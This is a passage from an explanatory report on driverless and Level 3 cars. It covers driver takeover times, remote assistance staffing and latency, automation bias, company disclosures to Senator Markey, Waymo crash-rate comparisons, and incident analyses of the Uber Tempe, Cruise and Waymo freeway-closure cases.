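Drivers may also mistake a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose a warning that adapts to the driver. The car would use cabin sensors and the traffic outside to predict how long the driver needs to take over, then add a buffer. In one experiment comparing buffers of 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' limit. The prediction would have to be especially good for slow drivers, who are the hardest to predict from an average.

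Only a few manufacturers have sold or leased Level 3 cars. Honda leased a small number in Japan from 2021, and BMW introduced a system for traffic jams in Germany in 2024. Mercedes is moving away from Level 3 in the United States.

### Driving from a distance

The video sent to a remote driver and the commands sent back to the car both arrive late. If the two delays total 0.3 seconds, a car at 30 mph travels 4 metres after an event before any command could take effect, not counting the driver's reaction time.

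Hans, Walter and Adamy (2025), in *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains*, note that latency and poor video make it harder for remote drivers to keep track of a scene. They also write that most earlier experiments took place in simulators or controlled environments, with untrained participants. Their data came from public streets in Las Vegas between August 2023 and October 2024, where remote drivers for the company Vay drove converted Kia electric cars from a station with three screens.

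The remote drivers' average speed rose mainly over their first 300 km and levelled off at 21 to 25 km/h from about 400 km. At that speed, 400 km takes about 17 hours. Their control of the car improved with experience up to 600 km. Hans and colleagues measured control by counting events such as braking harder than 2.5 m/s².

Vay supported the work, and two of the three researchers worked there. Distance per minute is also an imperfect measure of skill, because it depends on traffic and slower drivers may be safer. Still, the results suggest that experiments with beginners underestimate what trained remote drivers can do.

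Most of this doesn't apply to remote assistance, where the car's own software does the steering and practice at steering with delayed video is irrelevant. Hans and Walter hypothesize that assistance needs less bandwidth and tolerates more latency than remote driving, but they did not measure this.

The time an assistant takes to understand the scene probably matters more than the connection delay. During a delay of 0.3 seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves about 40 centimetres. If the assistant needs 10 seconds to understand the scene, the pedestrian moves 14 metres, and an answer that was right for the first image may be wrong when it arrives. The latency figures that companies publish for their connections don't include the time the assistant needs.

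Switching between vehicles adds to the problem, because an assistant who sees nothing of a trip until the request arrives starts every case out of the loop and has to work out where the car is, what it was trying to do and what has changed. A narrow camera view may hide the reason for the hold-up, such as a police officer standing to one side. Bainbridge's argument and the experiment by Endsley and Kiris both suggest that assistants will decide more slowly as a result, but findings from a control room or a navigation task can't be used to estimate the delay in seconds.

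A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could have staff answer recorded requests with known correct answers, and vary the camera view, the delay and whether the previous request came from another car. Average response times and error rates would be useful, but the slowest and worst answers would matter more, for the same reason as in takeovers.

### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong suggestion despite evidence against it. A remote worker who approves a car's proposed path without noticing a cyclist in the way makes an error of commission.

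*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA, points out that organisations usually introduce automated aids to reduce human error. In the experiment it describes, people with an imperfect aid did somewhat better overall than people without one, but much worse on the events that the aid missed. An aid can therefore improve average performance while worsening it in the cases where the person was supposed to be the safeguard.

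Automation bias matters for how a car phrases its request. Asking "The signal is dark, may I go?" encourages the worker to say yes, while asking "Is the signal lit, unlit or hidden?" requires the worker to look. But an open question takes longer to answer, and it won't help if the worker misreads the picture. Workers do make mistakes at this step, as one did when answering a car in Austin, Texas, but a single case can't establish that automation bias was the cause.

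### Rare mistakes are easier to miss

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed this low-prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered images for a target. People missed about 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

When a car asks for help very readily, few of its requests involve real errors. The earlier calculation for the invented fleet, which would make 100 serious errors if it never asked, assumed that staff always answered correctly. Suppose instead that they miss 10% of the errors sent to them when errors are fairly common among the requests, 20% when they are uncommon and 30% when they are very rare.

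| How readily the cars ask | Errors among the requests | Errors never sent to staff | Errors staff overlook | Total errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very readily | 99 of 20,099 | 1 | 30 | 31 |
| Readily | 95 of 2,095 | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Reluctantly | 80 of 280 | 20 | 8 | 28 |

Asking very readily leaves the most errors here, even without counting the time spent on needless questions, although it would leave only one if the staff were perfect. A developer choosing a threshold therefore can't treat the human error rate as fixed, because the threshold may change it.

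It is uncertain how strongly the effect applies to remote assistance. Approving one proposed path after another resembles searching for a rare fault, but when the assistant is asked to read a sign or say which lane is open, every request contains something to find.

### What simulators leave out

Only 5 of the 129 experiments in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used real cars. In their statistical model, the simulator's realism had no significant effect on average takeover times, which gives some reason to trust timings measured in simulators. The manoeuvres may be less reliable, since Gold and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated accelerations may differ from those in a real car.

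Liang and colleagues compared the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded. The recorded takeovers averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the experiments. The people in the manufacturers' cars were probably watching the road, while many of the people in the experiments were looking at a screen, so the difference doesn't show that simulators slow people down.

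Volunteers also know that something is likely to happen. A typical session lasts less than an hour, while a driver with a reliable Level 3 car might go for months without an urgent request to take over. The second takeover in an experiment is about a second faster than the first, so studies that average several takeovers may underestimate how long drivers would take in a real emergency.

A simulator reproduces remote assistance more closely than it reproduces driving, because remote assistants also work in front of screens. Simulator experiments still leave out the late hours of a long, dull shift and the knowledge that a mistake could hurt someone.

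### Training and displays that help

Practice helps people with at least the situations they have practised. Hans and colleagues compared several ways of preparing remote drivers for their area and found that the most detailed training on local conditions had notable advantages. Local knowledge might also help remote assistants, who have to recognise the same junctions, but the study's data cannot confirm this.

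Novel situations are harder to train for. Bainbridge observed that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies and give people practice at solving problems with the information they have. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice on the job.

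Wolfe and colleagues later found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people miss fewer rare ones. A remote assistance company could run similar sessions using recorded requests. Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Clearly marking the recordings as practice should avoid that problem.

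Better warnings also help drivers respond faster. In one experiment listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual takeover request and 1.97 seconds when it came with a sound. Regulation 157 requires the car to switch off any non-driving activity on its built-in screens as soon as it issues a request. This doesn't stop drivers from using their phones, and handheld devices caused some of the longest delays in the meta-analysis.

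A sound can alert the driver to act, but it doesn't show what to do. Eriksson and colleagues argue that displays should also help the driver decide, for example by marking which lane is free. The marking is reliable only if the car has interpreted the scene correctly, and in a novel situation it may not have. A driver who trusts the marking could then steer into the wrong lane, but checking it adds another task in the same few seconds. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer advice made performance worse because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway, and checking the computer only added to their workload.

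## Company records: how remote assistance works and how much is known of its use

Companies that run driverless vehicles log their remote assistance sessions, so they can find out how long remote staff take to answer and how often they are wrong without using a simulator. Little of this was public when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to seven developers in February 2026. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives the answers from Aurora, which runs driverless trucks. The other six, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, work mainly on passenger vehicles and had all replied by the end of March. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the answers and adds figures from later correspondence.

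Lawyers or public-policy executives signed six of the seven letters, and they were writing to a senator who had already criticised the practice. The letters are good evidence of what each company's staff are allowed to do, but weaker evidence of how well the work goes.

### A request at Waymo

Waymo's letter gives the most detail. The car's software contacts remote agents when a scene is ambiguous, and it may do so even when it could confidently proceed alone. The agents do not watch the cars for trouble.

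An assignment system then looks for a free agent certified for that type of request. Agents work from a common pool and are not assigned to particular cars. Their tasks range from checking whether a car is occupied or clean to the harder work of suggesting a path around an obstacle.

Waymo's software keeps driving while it waits for a remote agent, and most of the time it resolves the question before the agent replies. Otherwise, an answer arrives on average within "a matter of seconds", including the agent's time to review the scene. Waymo did not give an exact figure or a worst case.

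The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect, and it can reject the advice or delay following it. In a video that Waymo cites, an agent suggests a route, and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that route. Once the road clears, the car reverses to make room, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. The agent then returns to the pool of available agents.

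This check works best against advice that would steer the car into something its sensors can detect, and is weaker when the agent misinterprets a sign or light, because the car may have asked for exactly that information. All seven companies claimed their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts this, partly because a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus after an agent gave it a wrong answer.

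A senior group called the Event Response Team, which works only in the United States, handles collisions, police and towing. It can also prompt a car stopped next to the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, the team had used this tool only in training. Waymo doesn't count it as remote driving, but under the test that Shi and colleagues propose, whether it counts depends on where the command enters the car's software.

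In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, which included a site visit of several days, and confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice. Such audits check training and procedures. Waymo reported no figures from the audit on how often the cars send requests for help or how often agents are wrong.

### Seventy agents and a growing fleet

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any given time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The cars drove over four million miles a week. Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare* gave 70 as the size of the whole workforce, but keeping 70 agents on duty day and night takes about 300 people working 40-hour weeks.

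These figures set an upper limit on how much help the cars received. Seventy agents supply about 42 million seconds of work in a week, or 10.6 seconds for each of the four million miles driven. Assuming the cars averaged 15 mph, each mile took 240 seconds. If each agent handles one request at a time, the cars could have been receiving help for at most 4.4% of their driving time. The true share must be lower, since agents spend some time waiting and some deal with crashes and towing.

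The fleet has grown since then. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). Waymo's recall filings in November covered 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (AutoSpies). Paid rides rose from 400,000 to more than 500,000 a week, according to *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (Infobae, 2026). The press was still quoting February's figure of 70 agents in September, so the current ratio of agents to cars is unclear.

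If the fleet grows from 4,000 to 20,000 cars and each car drives as far as before, requests per mile will have to fall by 80% to keep the total number of requests the same.

### Who may move the car

| Company | Remote staff | What they may do | Stated one-way delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Give information or advice | None given |
| May Mobility | Michigan, "relatively small number" | Suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms |
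| Motional | Nevada | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | Give "limited, structured input" | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Give advice, change the path, nudge the car, or drive it at up to 10 mph | None given |
| Waymo | About 70 on duty, half of them in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines | Answer questions, suggest a path, or in rare cases prompt a 2 mph move to the shoulder | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
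| Zoox | Several US centres | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 ms |

Tesla's staff have the widest powers. They can take direct control of a car, but only when it is stationary or nearly so, its own software grants access, and everything else has failed. Tesla says this lets a car stuck in a bad place move without waiting for a first responder or field worker.

Aurora, May Mobility and Zoox have ruled out remote driving. May Mobility's staff have no access to steering or brakes, and Aurora adds that an intruder cannot take remote control of a truck that doesn't accept it. If an Aurora truck gets no reply, it should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Motional also rules out remote driving, and may send someone to the car when advice doesn't solve the problem. Tesla's approach could clear a blocked lane sooner, but it brings back the danger of steering by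 delayed video. The speed limit reduces that danger, since a car at 10 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in 0.3 seconds.

Markey's office objects that each company has set its own threshold for acceptable delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Tesla, the only company whose staff may drive cars remotely above very low speeds, published no figure for delay. Delay is probably a minor concern for the other companies, because their agents spend far longer studying the picture than the signal takes to travel.

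Working conditions also differ. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's staff take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Neither company published error rates by hour of the shift, which would show whether the difference affects how often staff make errors.

### The number that every company withheld

Markey asked how often vehicles request help, for example per mile or per trip, and how often the answer changes what the vehicle does. None of the seven companies gave a figure. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies count such things differently, so the numbers could mislead. Tesla and Waymo cited trade secrets, and Nuro also mentioned security.

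Waymo gave two further reasons. It said software improvements have "materially reduced" requests per mile, so requests grow more slowly than mileage. It also said the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, so Waymo considers the raw count "not material" to how well the system performs.

Markey argues that a car that often needs human guidance is less autonomous than its maker claims, and that the public can't judge the risk without knowing how often cars need this help. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he has asked NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, to investigate.

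In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, Miller (2026) thinks the senator is attacking the wrong thing. He considers a car well designed if it recognises the limits of its competence and requests help, since it would otherwise have to freeze or guess. He faults the industry for preferring not to talk about remote assistance.

Waymo published neither the number of requests its cars send nor the number that agents answer. It is right that the first number would mislead on its own, but that is a reason to publish both. For example, two hypothetical fleets might each send 200 requests per 1,000 miles. If the cars resolve 95% of the requests themselves in one fleet and 20% in the other, agents answer 10 requests in the first and 160 in the second.

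A falling rate of help requests is also hard to interpret by itself. It may mean that the cars drive better, or that the developer has raised the uncertainty threshold for requesting help, perhaps because staff were overloaded. Only error rates over the same period could show which explanation is right.

Motional came closest to disclosing how often its cars need remote help, but it gave no totals. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual static obstacles. That share is now about 6%, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. If all other kinds of request had stayed as frequent as before, the total would have fallen by 89%. But the same shares would result if the cars needed as much help with obstacles as before and far more with everything else.

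The best figures on how often self-driving cars use remote assistance date from 2023 and come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. That November, after *The New York Times* reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. The company told CNBC that a car started a session every four to five miles on average and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Like Waymo, Vogt said that cars often sent requests early and then resolved the situation without help.

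If Cruise's cars averaged 15 mph, its figures imply that sessions lasted roughly 20 to 50 seconds. Waymo had fewer agents per car in early 2026, with one for every 43. That suggests its cars needed less help, but the staffing figures alone can't establish this, because the ceiling of 4.4% is above the top of Cruise's range.

### Crashes per million miles

Waymo is much more open about crashes. It regularly publishes a comparison with human drivers, and the latest edition covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in five urban areas. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's rate is 82% lower, which amounts to 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Its rate of crashes with serious or fatal injuries was 95% lower. The comparison counts crashes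 regardless of who was at fault.

Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports that federal rules require it to file. It estimates the crash rate for human drivers from police records and mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police.

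That last step raises the human rate. If 32% of crashes are missing, the recorded number has to be divided by 0.68. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage 74%. The comparison for serious injuries doesn't use this adjustment.

The choice of benchmark matters too. In data up to December 2025, Waymo's injury crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles were similar, at 0.77 and 0.90 per million miles, while the human benchmark rates were 7.47 and 2.50. Waymo's rate was therefore 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco and 64% below it in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rates differed between the two cities.

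Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They read the federal reports on automated vehicles one by one and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, instead of adjusting the human figures upwards. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans.

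ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that the study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and only 64 qualifying Waymo crashes. With so few crashes, chance alone gives the study's estimate a range of about 60% to 76%. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was very small. Its overall rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

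Two different methods thus produce results in the same direction, and errors in either seem unlikely to explain a gap this large. However, the IIHS study can't confirm the newer figures, because it ends in 2024 and relies on mileage reported by Waymo. It gives no rates for other companies because only Waymo supplied its mileage.

Both comparisons use the average for all human drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo itself points out that its areas get almost no snow and that the comparison doesn't account for the time of day. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has too few miles to assess fatal crashes separately. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need about 43 more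 years to reach the 8.8 billion miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated.

### Good averages and bad surprises

A fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle rare events badly. Suppose one mile in 1,000 contains something unusual, and on those miles a car has 37.7 injury crashes per million miles, ten times the human average. If its rate on all other miles is 0.63, its overall rate is 0.67, the same as Waymo's. These inputs are invented, but they show that the published average is compatible with a much higher crash rate in unusual scenes.

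Many failures are not counted because nobody is hurt. AutoSpies lists eleven incidents in October and November 2026 involving Waymo cars and closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury. The comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, so a crash there might not have counted either. A car that blocks a fire engine doesn't add to the crash rate unless something hits it.

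Koopman similarly complains in Infobae that safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down edge cases and traffic jams. San Francisco's city government now believes that robotaxis work well in ordinary conditions and fail in unusual ones, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*. Domonoske (2026), in *Are robotaxis finally here?*, contrasts common human mistakes, such as speeding, with the "weirder mistakes" of driverless cars. Waymo says its cars avoided 841 injury crashes, and a city may reasonably welcome that while still objecting to what happens in a power cut.

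The crash rate also measures the cars and their agents together. Some injuries may have been avoided because an agent told a car which lane was closed, and the published data are not enough to separate the agents' contribution from the software's.

### Figures that would settle the question

A handful of measurements would show how far a fleet depends on people. The companies' logs should already contain most of them.

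- Requests per 1,000 miles, divided into those the car resolved alone, those in which an agent confirmed the car's plan, and those in which the answer changed it.
- The time from request to answer, including the slowest 1% and the busiest hour of the year. An average of "a matter of seconds" is compatible with waits of many minutes during a blackout.
- How often agents were wrong, and how often the car followed the wrong advice. Waymo already scores its agents on correctness and handling time.
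- How long cars stood in a traffic lane while waiting, and how often someone had to go out and fetch one.

The most direct measure would be the share of trips that a car could not have finished without a remote agent's answer. Developers could estimate it by replaying logged requests in simulation with the answer withheld, then counting the trips in which the car stays where it is. Trips that the car still completes a minute later would not count, because the agent only saved time.

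Companies would first need to agree on definitions, as May Mobility's objection implies, starting with whether a confirmation check counts as a request. The trade-secret argument seems weaker for fleet-wide totals than for operating manuals or detailed incident logs. A rival could use a quarterly rate of answered requests to judge roughly how mature Waymo's software is, but would learn little about how to build it.

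## Incident reports: the car misread the situation and drove on

Remote assistance logs omit cases in which a car confidently misread a scene and never requested help. These mistakes usually become known through a crash, a video or a complaint. Investigators and companies have described several in enough detail to show roughly where the software went wrong.

### A woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe

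On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system (ADS), with a safety driver at the wheel. In its 2019 final report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

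| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
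| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was still about 110 metres away, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It used an object's earlier positions to work out where the object was going, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. Two positions a second apart are enough to show that someone is crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second. After each new label, the software had only one position, which gives no speed, so it treated her as stationary.

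When the software kept the same label for an object long enough to predict its path, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would travel along that lane. Uber had not designed the system to handle pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

By the time the software determined that she was in the car's path, the car could no longer steer round her. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because false alarms had caused needless hard braking. During the delay, the software could check the hazard and the safety driver could take over. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. It then began to slow gently and sounded an alert, 0.2 seconds before it hit her at 39 mph.

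Removing the delay would probably not have prevented the collision. If the car had braked at 7 m/s², the hardest braking Uber allowed, as soon as the delay began, it would still have hit her at about 17 mph, even if the brakes had reached full force instantly. But the same braking stops a car from 44 mph in about 28 metres, and a correct prediction three seconds before impact would have left roughly twice that distance.

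The safety driver was the only person who could have stepped in, and the alert came too late to help her. The NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and braked only after it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the ADS was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

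The software's part in this crash is unusually well documented, though it is less certain what an attentive driver would have done. The NTSB judged that such a driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. But in test-track experiments by Victor and colleagues, some drivers crashed even with their eyes on the obstacle.

### A pull-over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet, according to The Verge's *California gives Waymo the green light to expand robotaxi operations*.

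In January 2024, Cruise published a technical analysis that its lawyers had commissioned from Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. A camera on the left captured the woman's feet and lower legs, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them as part of a person.

The software was programmed to pull over after a side impact, which is often sensible because it clears the lane and makes a second collision less likely. The car reached 7.7 mph before its final stop. Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, but it caused the harm because the software was wrong about where the woman was.

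The car started to pull over without waiting for a remote worker to approve the move. Asking first would have done little harm. Suppose that someone is trapped under the car in one collision out of 1,000, that moving in such a case counts as a loss of 100,000, and that waiting for an answer counts as a loss of 20. Moving without asking then has an expected loss of 100, five times the loss from waiting. But a remote worker might still have approved the move if the legs were hard to see on the screen.

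Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars that November and changed the software so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would take about five months to four and a half years to drive that far.

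Exponent was working for Cruise's lawyers, but its main finding went against the company, which makes that finding easier to believe. The analysis can't establish how much of the woman's injury came from the dragging rather than the two collisions before it. Cruise's early accounts to the press described the collision but didn't mention the dragging, so outsiders at first had no reason to ask about the pull-over.

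### Thirteen cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's driverless cars entered closed sections of freeway 13 times in April and May 2026, according to its recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had measures in place to improve how the cars recognised and responded to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

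Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding from San Mateo to San Francisco when their Waymo robotaxi drove through a construction zone. He recalled signs, lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up", according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Police chased the car, which eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood.

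Waymo said its cars entered the construction zone on 18 May because the software failed to recognise it, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. A car that fails to recognise a closure has misread the scene, but one that prioritises other hazards may identify every object correctly and still drive between the cones because it treats a merging lorry, for example, as the greater danger.

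The second failure resembles the case of the fallen tree and the solid line, in which a planner weighs penalties against each other. A hypothetical planner might give a penalty of 50 to braking sharply in front of fast traffic and 30 to crossing a line of cones. It would then cross the cones without registering any uncertainty that might trigger a request for help. Waymo's filing joins the two causes with "and/or" and doesn't break down the seven cars by cause, so outsiders can't tell how many had detected the cones.

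Waymo also didn't say whether any of the 13 cars contacted a remote agent. But it wrote that its operational changes "enable more Remote Assistance capability" once a car has entered a freeway construction zone, which suggests that agents could previously do less. Agents would still struggle to keep a car from entering, because at 65 mph it covers about 290 metres in 10 seconds and may be well inside the closure before they understand the scene.

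The recall covered all 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo rolled out new software between 16 and 29 June. According to Waymo, the software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, slows the car when it may be inside one, and responds better to emergency vehicles there. Waymo says freeway operations first resumed on 25 June, although Holt (2026) reported the return only on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

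### Eleven more after the repair

The entries began again in the autumn.

| Dates in 2026 | Cars that entered | What Waymo did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | 7 | Restricted freeway driving again, then issued a recall and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Limited freeway operations on 6 November |
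| 9 November | 3 | Stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide after California's ban |

Waymo intended its 6 November limits to reduce how often its cars encountered closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, for both commercial service and driverless testing. In its order, the DMV cited two events that happened before the three entries of 9 November. DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman gave the dates in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. On 6 November, another tried to pass highway patrol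 vehicles conducting a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

In a traffic break, police drive slowly across the lanes to hold everyone back. This one was meant to let workers clear debris. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several officers had to block the Waymo with their cruisers, and that the highway patrol had no communication with the company about the incident. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) adds that the car briefly used the shoulder. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow traffic to overtake, but Waymo has not published an explanation. It is also unclear whether Waymo counts this event among the eight.

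The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It noted that the November events followed an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo had made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. Waymo may still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel.

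Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company stressed that the encounters on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries.

On 19 November Waymo filed recall 26E086 over the closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the filing's description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. This wording points more towards a recognition failure than June's did. In its public statement, Waymo attributes the cars' entry into the lanes to unusual circumstances.

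Press reports differ on the number of cars in this recall. Rivers gives 4,488, which includes the fifth- and sixth-generation systems, and other outlets round it to "over 4,400" or "about 4,500". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gave 3,871, but that was the figure for June. A recall covers every car that runs the faulty software, so neither number shows how many cars malfunctioned. In June, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

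### One mistake, many cars

Shared software also explains why the entries came in clusters. Of the 24 entries Waymo has reported in 2026, five happened on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. If the eight autumn entries include the three near Burlingame, as their date suggests, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. Human drivers also follow each other through gaps in a line of cones, but they differ in eyesight, caution and local knowledge. Cars that share software may all make the same mistake at the same closure.

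Once one car has entered a closure, the company can close that stretch of road to the rest of its fleet, but only if someone or something notices the first entry within minutes. Waymo hasn't published how quickly it learned of each entry, or how far apart the seven cars on 18 May were.

Clusters also make a repair harder to verify. Suppose a fault appears on one day in 30, on average, and the company installs an update that does nothing. The chance that the next 30 days pass without the fault is (29/30)^30, or 36%. A company that counts cars instead of days might see the number of entries drop from seven to zero and conclude that the update worked.

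The published counts don't show whether June's software helped. It may have prevented many entries, since the fleet grew over the summer and Waymo has not published its freeway mileage. Calculating the failure rate would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars encountered. Eleven entries would be a failure rate of 1% if the cars encountered 1,100 closed lanes, but 0.01% if they encountered 110,000.

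### An officer behind passing traffic

Waymo filed a second recall, 26E087, on 19 November over a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* reports that an officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped completely at the line. Then, according to AutoSpies, cross-traffic briefly hid the officer from the car. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

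In the fuller accounts, the car hit another vehicle. Some press summaries describe a collision "involving an officer", which could be misread as meaning that the car hit him.

The car in May read the hand signal correctly but stopped following the instruction after losing sight of the person who gave it. Waymo had begun teaching its cars to interpret hand signals in 2016, and Digital Trends describes a demonstration in which one of its minivans obeyed a traffic officer at a junction with no working lights. Uber's software had a related weakness in Tempe, where it lost an object's history whenever the object's label changed. Waymo's cars had also set off too early after stopping for school buses, the subject of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

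Deciding how long an instruction should last is hard. If the software drops a "stop" two seconds after losing sight of the officer, a passing lorry may block the view for longer than that, and the car will drive on too early. If it keeps the "stop" for two minutes, the car blocks the junction after the officer has walked away. A safer rule would hold the car still until it sees the officer again, and request help if he hasn't reappeared within a few seconds. The car is already at a stop line, so the wait does little harm.

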